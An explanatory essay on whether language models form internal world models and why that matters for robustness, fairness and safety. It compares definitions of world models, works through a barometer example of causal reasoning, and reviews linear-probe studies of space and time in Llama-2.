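# Why world models matter for the robustness, fairness and safety of AI systems, and what it would mean for a model to have one

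## The claim and the ideas behind it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal model of whatever produces the data it receives. A chess program's record of where the pieces stand is a very simple example, and a neural network that predicts how the road will look just after the driver turns the wheel is a richer one. Programmers have deliberately built such models into machines since the 1960s. The newer question is whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, form world models that nobody designed, purely from training on text.

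In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extracted a rough map of the world from inside a language model. They wrote that it is critical to find out whether language models form a model of the world, and how they do it, in order to assess how robust, fair and safe AI systems are now and will be in future. They offered no argument for this claim, so anyone who wants to judge it has to supply one first.

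### What training leaves open

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network turns the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, combines the products and passes the results to the next layer. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

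Training starts from roughly random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The training program feeds in real text, say "Lyon lies to the south-east of", and looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, "Paris". The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

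Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In a later stage, post-training, developers use worked examples and rewards for good answers to refine the resulting text predictor for particular uses.

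As the network processes a text, each layer produces a new set of numbers called activations. In the Llama 2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each layer produces 4,096 to 8,192 of these numbers for each token. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as a city's location. These patterns arise without a programmer specifying them, because weights that produce them lower the penalty.

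The penalty depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, and two very different processes can produce the same probabilities. One network might complete the sentence about Lyon because "Lyon", "south-east" and "Paris" often occur together in its training text. Another might store something like coordinates for both cities and compute the direction. Both networks receive the same penalty on this sentence. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that nobody designed next-token prediction to teach a network how the world works. But the training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a network may learn this anyway, though we can't tell from the training method alone whether it has.

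### Two hypotheses and two claims

Gurnee and Tegmark set out two hypotheses. The first is that a language model learns a massive collection of correlations without any coherent model of the process that generated its training data. The second is that the network, by compressing the data during training, learns a compact, coherent model of that process, which they call a world model.

The second hypothesis is appealing because it requires the network to store less. For 1,000 cities there are 499,500 pairs, and a network that stored directions as separate associations would need an entry for each pair. A network with 1,000 sets of coordinates and one rule for comparing them could give the direction between any two. Since the number of weights is limited, training should favour the rule, provided the text mentions enough different pairs that storing them separately would take up a lot of the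 network's capacity. For a subject that comes up rarely, or always in the same few phrases, a handful of associations may need less space.

Researchers have disagreed about which hypothesis is closer to the truth. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a 2022 survey on a related question. It asked specialists in language processing whether some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and their answers split almost evenly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict text well learns a compressed representation of that world. Others, including Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text.

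There is a wide range between these positions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes language models as "bags of heuristics". A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without tracking the facts that determine what can happen next. Thousands of heuristics together can look much like knowledge. A single network could also have a decent model of geography and only loose rules of thumb about plumbing, so any question about whether it has a world model needs to specify the subject.

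Gurnee and Tegmark made two claims that are easy to confuse. Their claim about robustness, fairness and safety is about what people need to know. This is different from claiming that a world model makes a system robust, fair or safe, and it could be true even if having a world model made a system more dangerous. They cite five works on the risks of language models and advanced AI in support, but don't explain how any of them leads to the conclusion.

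*Language Models Represent Space and Time* showed that the locations of places across the world, the United States and New York City can be read off a model's activations, as can the dates of people, artworks and news. The abstract of the first version presented this as support for the view that language models learn "literal world models". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objected at once in *Muddles about Models* that correlations are not causal models, and that no competent person would place dozens of American cities in the Atlantic, as the extracted map did.

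In the version published the following year, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) wrote of "basic ingredients of a world model". They added that maps at several scales are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model, and that they conjecture, but have not shown, that the maps are part of a larger causal model. A "dynamic" model covers how things change, and a "causal" one covers what would follow if someone altered one of them. A map with Lyon and Paris in the right places shows the direction from one to the other, but it doesn't show what happens to the traffic between them when a bridge closes.

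Marcus disagreed with Gurnee and Tegmark about the evidence for world models, but agreed that the question matters for safety. He went further, arguing that safety will not come from systems that substitute correlation for structured representations of the world that people can question. That would make a world model a precondition of safe AI. Gurnee and Tegmark asked only for a better understanding of whether one exists, which is easier to defend.

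### An argument for the first claim

Suppose an assistant learned to give driving directions in a city by studying records of past journeys.

- **Robustness** is the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in. The assistant is robust if its directions still work on the day a burst water main closes a street.
- **Fairness** means that a system does not serve or treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. The assistant is unfair if its routes are reliable in the centre, where it had many journeys to learn from, and poor on the outlying estates.
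- **Safety** means that a system does not cause serious harm, whether through its own errors, through misuse or through the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The assistant is unsafe if it sends an ambulance into a flooded underpass.

Suppose the assistant gave good directions on 99 per cent of 10,000 test journeys. The argument from this result to Gurnee and Tegmark's claim has three steps.

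First, the score describes behaviour only on the journeys tested. Real use seldom stays close to those, so the inner workings matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were also in the training data. The report also found that performance tends to drop in languages that are scarce in the training data, a fairness problem that a test in English would miss.

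Second, how a model behaves on untested cases depends on what produced its good behaviour on the tested ones. In a medical example from Mitchell, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it did well on photographs like those it had trained on. They noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. In their data, pictures with rulers more often showed malignant lesions, so relying on rulers would improve the network's score on a test with similar photographs.

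Mitchell gives an equally stark example from the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. A trained system played with apparent skill until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, and then its performance collapsed. Both networks were small and specialised by present standards. They show that a network can score highly by relying on a rule of this kind, but not how often today's language models do.

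Third, heuristics and models of the world fail in different situations. A heuristic fails when the cue no longer matches the thing it stood for, as when a doctor lays a ruler beside a harmless mole. An assistant that relies on habits such as "drivers bound for the station turn left here" will fail when the left turn is closed, because the habit includes no information about where the other streets lead. Quanta Magazine describes a very similar experiment by researchers from Harvard and MIT. Their language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when they blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random.

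An assistant with a consistent street map could work out a detour, but it would fail wherever the map was wrong. If the map lacked a bridge, every journey that needed the bridge would suffer, on familiar routes as much as on new ones. Knowing whether the assistant relies on a map or on habits matters for robustness, fairness and safety together, because it helps people decide where to look for failures. They would check a map for errors district by district, but if the assistant relied on habits, they would look for journeys unlike those in the records and expect to find many of them on the outlying estates and in emergencies.

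More and better tests would often find the same failures without anyone having to look inside the system, so the strength of the argument depends on how many important cases are too rare, too dangerous or too new to test. Learning that a system uses heuristics also helps little until we know which ones. A world model does not remove every safety risk either, because some harm comes from using accurate knowledge for a bad goal.

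### From Craik's small-scale model to the present

The idea of an inner model is older than artificial intelligence. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by imitating events. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction. This lets an engineer find out that a bridge design is too weak without building the bridge and sending a train over it.

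Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of several frequencies to match the height of the tide. He argued that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. He expected such an organism to behave more safely and more competently. He also warned that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

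Early AI researchers built such models by hand. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a simple model of the blocks, but hand-made models like this did not work in more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

The idea returned in machine learning in 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system made of a learned model that predicts and a controller that acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the modern work to that design. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) revived it and did much to popularize the present use of the term. Ha and Schmidhuber built a player for a car-racing game out of three networks. The first compressed each video frame into a code of 32 numbers. The second predicted the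 probability P(z′ | a, z, h) of each possible next code z′, given the action a, the current code z and a running memory h of what had come before. The third, a controller with only 867 adjustable values, chose how to steer, accelerate and brake.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two networks on 10,000 runs of random driving, with no information about the score. When the controller received only the code for the current frame, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and it averaged 632 points. When the controller also received the predictor's memory, the average rose to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. A more elaborate controller without that memory averaged 788, so extra capacity explains at most part of the gain. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, they did very nearly what Craik had described by training a controller entirely inside the predictor's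 simulation of the game. The controller then worked in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber built a component to predict what follows an action, so nobody had to ask whether their system contained a world model. A language model has no component designed for this, so if it has a world model, researchers have to find it among the activations and show that it is one.

The term has since spread well beyond either use. Language models drew attention to it, as did progress in video generation and robotics, since a network that can predict what a camera will see after a robot moves its arm is useful for choosing the movement. The term also appeals to people who want something better than language models. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) presents world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations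 in the systems behind chatbots. The term has commercial appeal too. A column in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, *人人都在喊的世界模型，正在成为AI最大的“概念筐”* (2026), lists chipmakers, self-driving firms, robot manufacturers and video-generation teams that have adopted it, and its title calls the term AI's biggest "concept basket".

Zhu finds the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark extracted could well meet that definition if the language model uses it. It falls short of what Craik wanted, a working model of a process, because it is static.

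## Deciding what would count as having a world model

Zhu's broad definition covers both a static map and a network that predicts what follows an action. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes two stricter definitions. One requires representations that simulate aspects of the external world, and the other requires these representations to preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the agent's tasks need. The same result can be evidence of a world model under one definition but not another, so whether a system has one can't be settled until the person asking picks a definition.

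### Three things with one name

In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) argue that the term "world model" is used for representations, predictors and causal models without distinguishing them. Their example is a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Suppose the red block is leaning on the blue one. A state representation carries information about the current state, such as where each block is and that one leans on the other. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, so it can predict that the red block will fall if the gripper pushes the blue one away. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others. Because it includes the fact that the blue block holds the red one up, it can also predict what happens if a person lifts the blue block off the table, which the robot has never seen anyone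 do.

Each of these can be used to answer questions that the one before it can't, and people often misunderstand each other's arguments because they have different ones in mind. When Marcus objected to Gurnee and Tegmark's claim on the grounds that correlations are not causal models, he was applying the strongest sense. Their evidence concerned the weakest, so both sides could be right about what it showed.

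In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) draws a similar distinction using three models of the solar system. A printed map of the planets lets a reader work out how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, even though the answer isn't written on it. An orrery is a clockwork model whose planets move when someone turns a crank. It can show when the next eclipse will come, but not what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the present orbits are built into its gears. Answering that question requires a physical simulation that computes how the bodies pull on one another.

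The map corresponds to a state representation and the simulation to a causal model. The orrery is a transition model with no choice of action, since turning the crank moves everything along one fixed course. Andreas thinks being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on what questions the model can answer and how much work its user must do to get the answers. In 2024 he placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they ranked higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

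*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out a gap in the comparison. A map or an orrery is useful only to someone who can read it, and it is unclear what would do the reading inside a brain or a network. A network could contain an excellent map that the rest of the network does not use.

### A precise definition of the weakest sense

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that experimenters can test. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a neural network that controls its motors.

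The definition starts from the world, W, which here is the living room with the robot in it. An observation function, α (the camera), turns the world into the data that the network receives, which lies in X, the space of possible images. The network is a function f from X to a space of outputs Y, the commands to the motors. Partial knowledge of the world, such as where the robot is standing, is enough, so nobody has to describe W or α mathematically, which would be impractical for a real living room.

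The next step is to cut the network in two at one of its layers. The first part, f₁, turns an image into activations, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into motor commands, so the whole network is f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)).

The world model, M, is a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to get to it. A function φ simplifies the world directly, as when a person looks around the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. A function g reads a position off the activations, and is often a linear probe, a simple linear function fitted for that purpose. The activations contain the world model if, for every state w of the world,

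g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

On the left-hand side, the camera takes a picture, the first half of the network processes it, and the probe produces a position. The right-hand side is the position the person marked. If the robot is two metres from the door, the probe should give two metres, and it should remain accurate as the robot moves.

Without restrictions on g and φ, every network would count as having a world model. An experimenter could choose any g and define φ as whatever the left-hand side computes, and the two sides would agree by construction. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, or readings of a single neuron. A very complicated g could compute the robot's location itself, so its success would show only that the image contained the information and that the network had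 not destroyed it. For φ, they settle for functions that a person can understand, and they concede that this class is vague. In practice, human labellers often stand in for φ.

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the definition allows good approximations. How close the approximation must be depends on the context, and researchers differ widely on this. If a probe does much better than chance but is often wrong, the network may combine a partial world model with heuristics, as Li and colleagues think many networks do.

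### Conditions that rule out trivial cases

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. Suppose a beacon on the ceiling supplied the robot's coordinates along with each image. A linear function of the input would already give the position, so finding the position in the activations would not be evidence that the network had worked it out. Real cases are harder to spot. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure. They therefore write that more work is needed to establish that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found are learned in this sense.

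Their other example comes from a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change by a fixed rule. Suppose a system has three changing quantities, and a network receives successive measurements of just one number. Under mild conditions, seven of these measurements already contain a faithful picture of all three quantities (for n quantities, 2n + 1 measurements are enough). Finding such a picture in the network's activations would therefore be less remarkable than it looks, because the network may only have passed it along from its input.

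Comparing probes on the input with probes on the activations can also be unfair when a layer has many more values than the input, because a linear probe then has more values to combine. One remedy is to replace the first half of the network with a random function that outputs as many values as the layer. If no probe can recover M from its output, the trained network is probably doing something substantial.

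A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could compute M from the output. This condition excludes cases where the task forces the network to represent M. For example, a network trained to report whether a review is favourable must have that information in its activations. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, to describe abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. This condition excludes information that is present in the activations but unused. For example, the activations might consist of two parts, one containing the robot's position and the other containing everything that the second half of the network uses. The probe would succeed on the first part even though the position had no effect on the motors. This could easily happen in practice, because a linear function of thousands of activations has so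 many adjustable weights that it may pick out an aspect of the world that the network never uses.

In the strongest version, M determines the output completely, so there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a model inside ChatGPT, though it may be possible for small networks trained on tasks like modular arithmetic. The weaker version requires M to determine only some aspect of the output, which must vary from case to case. Their example is a 2017 experiment that found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, in a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron controlled the tone of the text but usually did not determine the next character.

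The word "causal" can be confusing here because it is used in two senses. Li and colleagues mean that M affects the network's output, whether or not M represents any causes in the world. An activation that tracks a barometer needle and changes the network's weather forecast would qualify, even though the needle doesn't cause the weather. Kori and Russo use "causal world model" in a much stronger sense, to mean a model of the mechanisms by which things in the world affect each other.

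Finally, a *local* world model satisfies the equations only for some states of the world. A language model adapted to short texts about a restricted setting might track the objects in that setting but show no sign of the same representation when processing other texts. Finding a world model in one domain therefore doesn't show that the system has one in general. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

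### Predicting what an action will do

None of these conditions requires M to represent how the world changes. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by receiving rewards, representing those effects is the main purpose of a world model.

*OpenWorldLib (2026)* lists the usual ingredients as three probability distributions. One gives the next state for the current state and action, p(s′ | s, a). The others give what the system observes in each state and what reward it receives. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep only the first, which they call the transition function. For them, a world model is any estimate P̂ that stays within a fixed error ε of the true probabilities:

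|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε.

If pushing the blue block makes the red one fall 90 per cent of the time, and ε is 0.05, the estimate has to lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Predicting a single step is enough for planning, provided the current state contains everything that matters for the next state. A planner can feed each predicted state back into the model to work out the likely result of a sequence of actions.

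Richens and colleagues explicitly exclude representations of the state alone from what they call a world model, and they name Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as an example of that other usage. Li and colleagues, in turn, note that Ha and Schmidhuber's "world models", taken as networks, don't necessarily contain a world model M. A network can predict well even if no simple function can read the state off its activations. A transition model can be used to answer more questions than a map, but a system that passes the test for a transition model may still fail Li and colleagues' test for a map.

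### One barometer, three systems

An example shows how the three senses differ. In a harbour town, air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days and high on the rest. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. A barometer needle tracks the pressure exactly. One day, someone who has not checked the pressure pushes the needle to "low" and holds it there. How likely is a storm?

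A system with only a state representation can infer today's pressure from a barometer's needle. That inference is right as long as nobody touches the barometer, but the system cannot forecast a storm.

The next system adds a transition model, learned from years of records in which nobody touched the needle. When the needle reads low, the system infers low pressure and correctly forecasts a storm with probability 0.8. If someone pushes the needle to a low reading, the system makes the same inference and gives the same forecast, which is now wrong. Its estimate of how often storms follow low pressure is still right, but it is inferring the pressure from a needle that no longer tracks it.

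The third system has a causal model in which pressure affects the needle and pressure affects storms, with no arrow from the needle to anything else. The probability of any combination of the three is then

P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains how to compute the effect of setting a variable from outside. The modeller replaces the factor that normally determines this variable and leaves the others alone. Here the middle factor goes, because a hand now determines where the needle points. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, so the chance of a storm is

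0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

Pushing the needle down does nothing to the weather, so the chance of a storm is 0.31, the same as on an ordinary day. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, writes this probability as P(storm | do(needle low)). He writes the chance of a storm when the needle is merely observed to be low, which is 0.8, as P(storm | needle low).

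| Question | State representation | Transition model from untouched records | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched the needle and it reads low. Is the pressure low? | Yes (right) | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
| How likely is a storm after that reading? | No answer | 0.8 (right) | 0.8 (right) |
| How likely is a storm after someone pushes the needle low? | No answer | 0.8 (wrong) | 0.31 (right) |

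A common cause can be harder to recognise than it is in the case of a barometer and a storm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency that a woman cannot feel makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. On days when she eats a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her condition, the probability is 0.26 either way. Someone who knew only the correlation would advise her to give up bananas, which would not reduce her migraines.

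More records of the same kind would not help the transition model, because the needle and the pressure always agree in them. The records fit a world in which pressure moves the needle and causes the storms, but they fit equally well a world in which pressure moves the needle and the needle causes the storms. The first gives 0.31 for a pushed needle, and the second gives 0.8. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) makes the general point that passive observation alone cannot establish what an intervention will do, however much data there is. That takes experiments or assumptions about what causes what. It is harder to say whether this limits language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

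A transition model can correctly predict what follows when someone pushes the needle if pushing is one of its actions and the records include it, but its accuracy also depends on how people decided when to push. Suppose the harbour master holds the needle at "low" only on days when the radio reports low pressure. Storms will follow 80 per cent of those days, and a model that includes his action but not the pressure will wrongly predict an 80 per cent chance of a storm whenever anyone holds the needle there. If he instead tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to hold it, storms will follow 31 per cent of the days on which he does, and the model will learn the correct probability.

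Kori and Russo state the general conditions under which an action-conditioned prediction gives the effect of an action. Either the actions were random, or nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the action and the outcome. Each action must also have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation, and the recorded outcome must be the same as if the action had been set from outside. If these conditions aren't met, the prediction only gives what tends to follow the action.

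Even a perfect transition model can't answer some causal questions. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables that change in the same time step, where one affects the other. The transition function gives the probability of each pair of next values, and almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with either variable causing changes in the other. An agent that only needs to choose among its usual actions doesn't need to know the causal direction, but the direction matters when something outside those actions happens, for example when the needle rusts in place and someone wants to know whether the weather will now stay the same.

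Pearl ranks counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, above predictions about interventions. For example, if a storm followed a low barometer reading yesterday, would it still have come if someone had held the needle at "high"? The barometer model is enough to answer yes, because in it the needle has no effect on the storm. Experiments alone cannot answer most counterfactual questions. A doctor who gave a patient a drug cannot go back and see how that patient would have done without it. Answering such questions requires knowing the equations that determine each variable from its causes, or at least some properties of those equations.

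### Whether to look inside or watch what the system does

Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from performance alone. They point out that a tic-tac-toe program could store every possible sequence of moves in a table and look up the resulting board. The program would never make a mistake, but calling the table a model of the game seems unhelpful. They contrast their approach with work that judges a model by its outputs, for example by testing whether those outputs are consistent with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

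Richens and colleagues judge whether an agent has a world model by its behaviour. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one can reconstruct an environment's transition function from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent alone, and they count this as the agent having learned a world model. The method does not require access to activations, which matters when a company keeps a network's weights private. It also avoids an ambiguity in probing, where the experimenter trains the probe on labelled examples, so the world model could be in the network, in the probe or partly in both.

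They raise a subtler objection to experiments that alter a representation and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. They argue that expecting the agent to respond sensibly comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model, so the reasoning may be circular. The objection applies to anyone who takes a sensible response for granted, but it is weaker against an experimenter who measures the response and would accept a negative result, as in the experiment on the Amazon reviews.

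Judging by behaviour also has drawbacks, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may reveal little of that knowledge in its choices, though probing could still find it. Their result also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table of good choices could therefore count as containing a world model by their standard. Li and colleagues would want to know whether the system computes its choices using a representation of the state.

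The lookup table is a stronger objection in small domains than in large ones. Tic-tac-toe has roughly 550,000 possible move sequences, which any laptop can store. Chess has far too many for any computer to store, so a program that plays well from positions nobody has recorded must be doing something other than looking them up. Good behaviour across a large and varied set of new cases is therefore strong evidence against pure memorisation. It is weaker evidence against heuristics, which can also cover many new cases before they fail. This is one reason Li and colleagues want to examine the model's internal workings.

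### Language models as trivial world models of text

On one reading, every language model has a world model by definition. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, treats the text so far as the state and adding a token as the only action. The next state is then the old text plus the new token. This rule satisfies the formal definition of a transition model, with no error. The language model's role is to choose the action, by giving each possible token a probability.

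Dubois calls this a degenerate special case and uses it to argue against a sharp divide between language models and world models. But it is no evidence that a system knows anything, because the rule for adding a token is the same whatever the network's weights are. A network with random weights that produces gibberish would also pass. *OpenWorldLib* raises a related objection, that many tasks fit the standard probability distributions without serving the purpose of a world model.

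Li and colleagues' framework keeps the world W separate from the data X, which blocks the trivial reading that the world is the text and the world model is a copy of it. On that reading, M can be read straight off the input, so the model fails the condition of being learned. Dubois also distinguishes the tokens, which he calls an interface, from whatever the network represents in its activations. When a language model reads a report about the harbour, the text is X and the air pressure is part of W. We cannot tell from the definition of a token whether the activations encode the pressure, or whether the network would still forecast a storm after reading that someone had pushed the barometer's needle.

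## Looking for a map inside the model

Researchers who want to know whether a network's activations encode air pressure, or any other property of the world, usually start by fitting a linear probe. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations, and fit a linear function that predicts the property from them. They then test the function on inputs they had set aside. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. The standard example for geography and history is Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study, whose data later researchers have used to argue both for and against a map inside the model.

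### Fitting a probe step by step

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists, with a location or a date for every entry. Three lists contain places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; 31,321 songs, films and books released since 1950; and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. The world list mixes cities with lakes, islands and famous buildings. It leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a language model is unlikely to know about them.

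The test requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers used models with public weights: three Llama-2 models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and six smaller Pythia models. They entered a name, such as "Los Angeles", into each model and recorded the activations that each layer produced at the name's last token. The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so at "Los" the name could still be "Los Alamos".

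For a given layer of Llama-2-70B, the largest of the models, let A be a table with one row per place and 8,192 columns, one for each activation, and let Y be a table with the true latitude and longitude of each place. The probe is a table of weights, W, and its predictions are AW. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily large weights count against the probe. This method is called ridge regression, and it has an exact solution (I is the identity matrix):

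W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

Without the second term, a probe with 8,192 weights for each coordinate could fit quirks of the training places and then fail on new ones. To choose λ, they checked how well each training place could be predicted from all the others. They then scored the finished probe on separate test places.

The score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0.

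### What the probes found in 2023

The table gives the test scores for Llama-2-70B at a layer 60 per cent of the way through the network.

| List | Linear probe (R²) | Nonlinear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
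| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Llama-2 is old and weak by 2026 standards, so these scores from 2023 are not an estimate of what current models encode. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 neurons, which can fit curved relationships that a linear probe can't. It scored barely higher than the linear probe on some lists and slightly lower on others. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the activations encode space and time linearly.

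Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Giving the model the bare name or asking for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. New York City had the lowest score, as expected, because most of its schools, churches and housing projects are obscure.

Larger models did better. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world test on many other model families and found the same trend, with a recognisable map even in very small models. Accuracy also varied considerably between regions. Since larger models usually produce more activations per token, Godey and colleagues checked whether the extra numbers alone could explain the trend. When they doubled the number of activations by attaching a copy of each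 set to itself, the scores fell slightly. This is a weak check, because a copy gives a linear probe no new information, useful or accidental.

An R² of about 0.9 still allows large errors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, refitted the world probe on Llama-2-7B and found that half of its predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. That is accurate enough to tell Spain from Poland, but an error of that size easily puts a city on the American east coast in the Atlantic, as Marcus had complained.

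### A map built from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out the main way such a result can mislead. Suppose the activations contain no coordinates, only a separate feature for each country that is active when a place is in that country. A probe for latitude can give the France feature a weight of 46 and the Peru feature a weight of −10. It will then output 46 degrees north for every place in France and 10 degrees south for every place in Peru. The plotted predictions will look like a rough world map, but the network supplied only the country of each place. The geometry came from the true coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe.

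A probe could score well by identifying only each place's country. Barenholtz calculated the R² for a method that always answers with the average position of the place's country. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than the 0.911 that the probe achieved on Llama-2-70B. The probe's score therefore can't show whether the model encodes a map or only which country each place is in.

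To separate the two, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without any places from one country, then tested it on that country. They repeated this for each country. If Peru is left out, the regression has no examples to set the weight for a Peruvian feature, so a probe built only from country features should place Lima no better than chance. If the activations encode position, the weights fitted to other countries should also work for Lima.

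They measured the error for Lima, for example, as the share of all places whose predicted position is closer to the real Lima than Lima's own predicted position is. Random predictions give an average error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error was 0.071 when a place's country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was left out. Leaving out whole American states raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out boroughs of New York City raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

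An error of 0.164 is much better than chance, which counts against the simplest version of the country-label explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark still called the result weak evidence, for two reasons. First, the probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. They suggested that the model has its own layout, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. Second, a modified country-label explanation is still possible, because the activations could contain features for larger or overlapping regions, such as "in South America" or "Spanish-speaking". A probe fitted to Chile, Bolivia and Ecuador could use these features to put Lima in roughly the right part of the world.

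In another check, they held out a whole type of place, such as natural features, when training the probe. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe does not depend on unrelated codes for the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes. It could still be relying on region labels, though, because a label for Peru would apply to a Peruvian lake as well as to Lima.

More recent work suggests that labels and maps may not be real alternatives. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as latitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that searches for whichever functions of location it can predict best from the activations. Applied to Llama-2-7B and 17,381 places from the United States list, the probe found functions that vary smoothly across the country, some of which were easier to predict than latitude and longitude.

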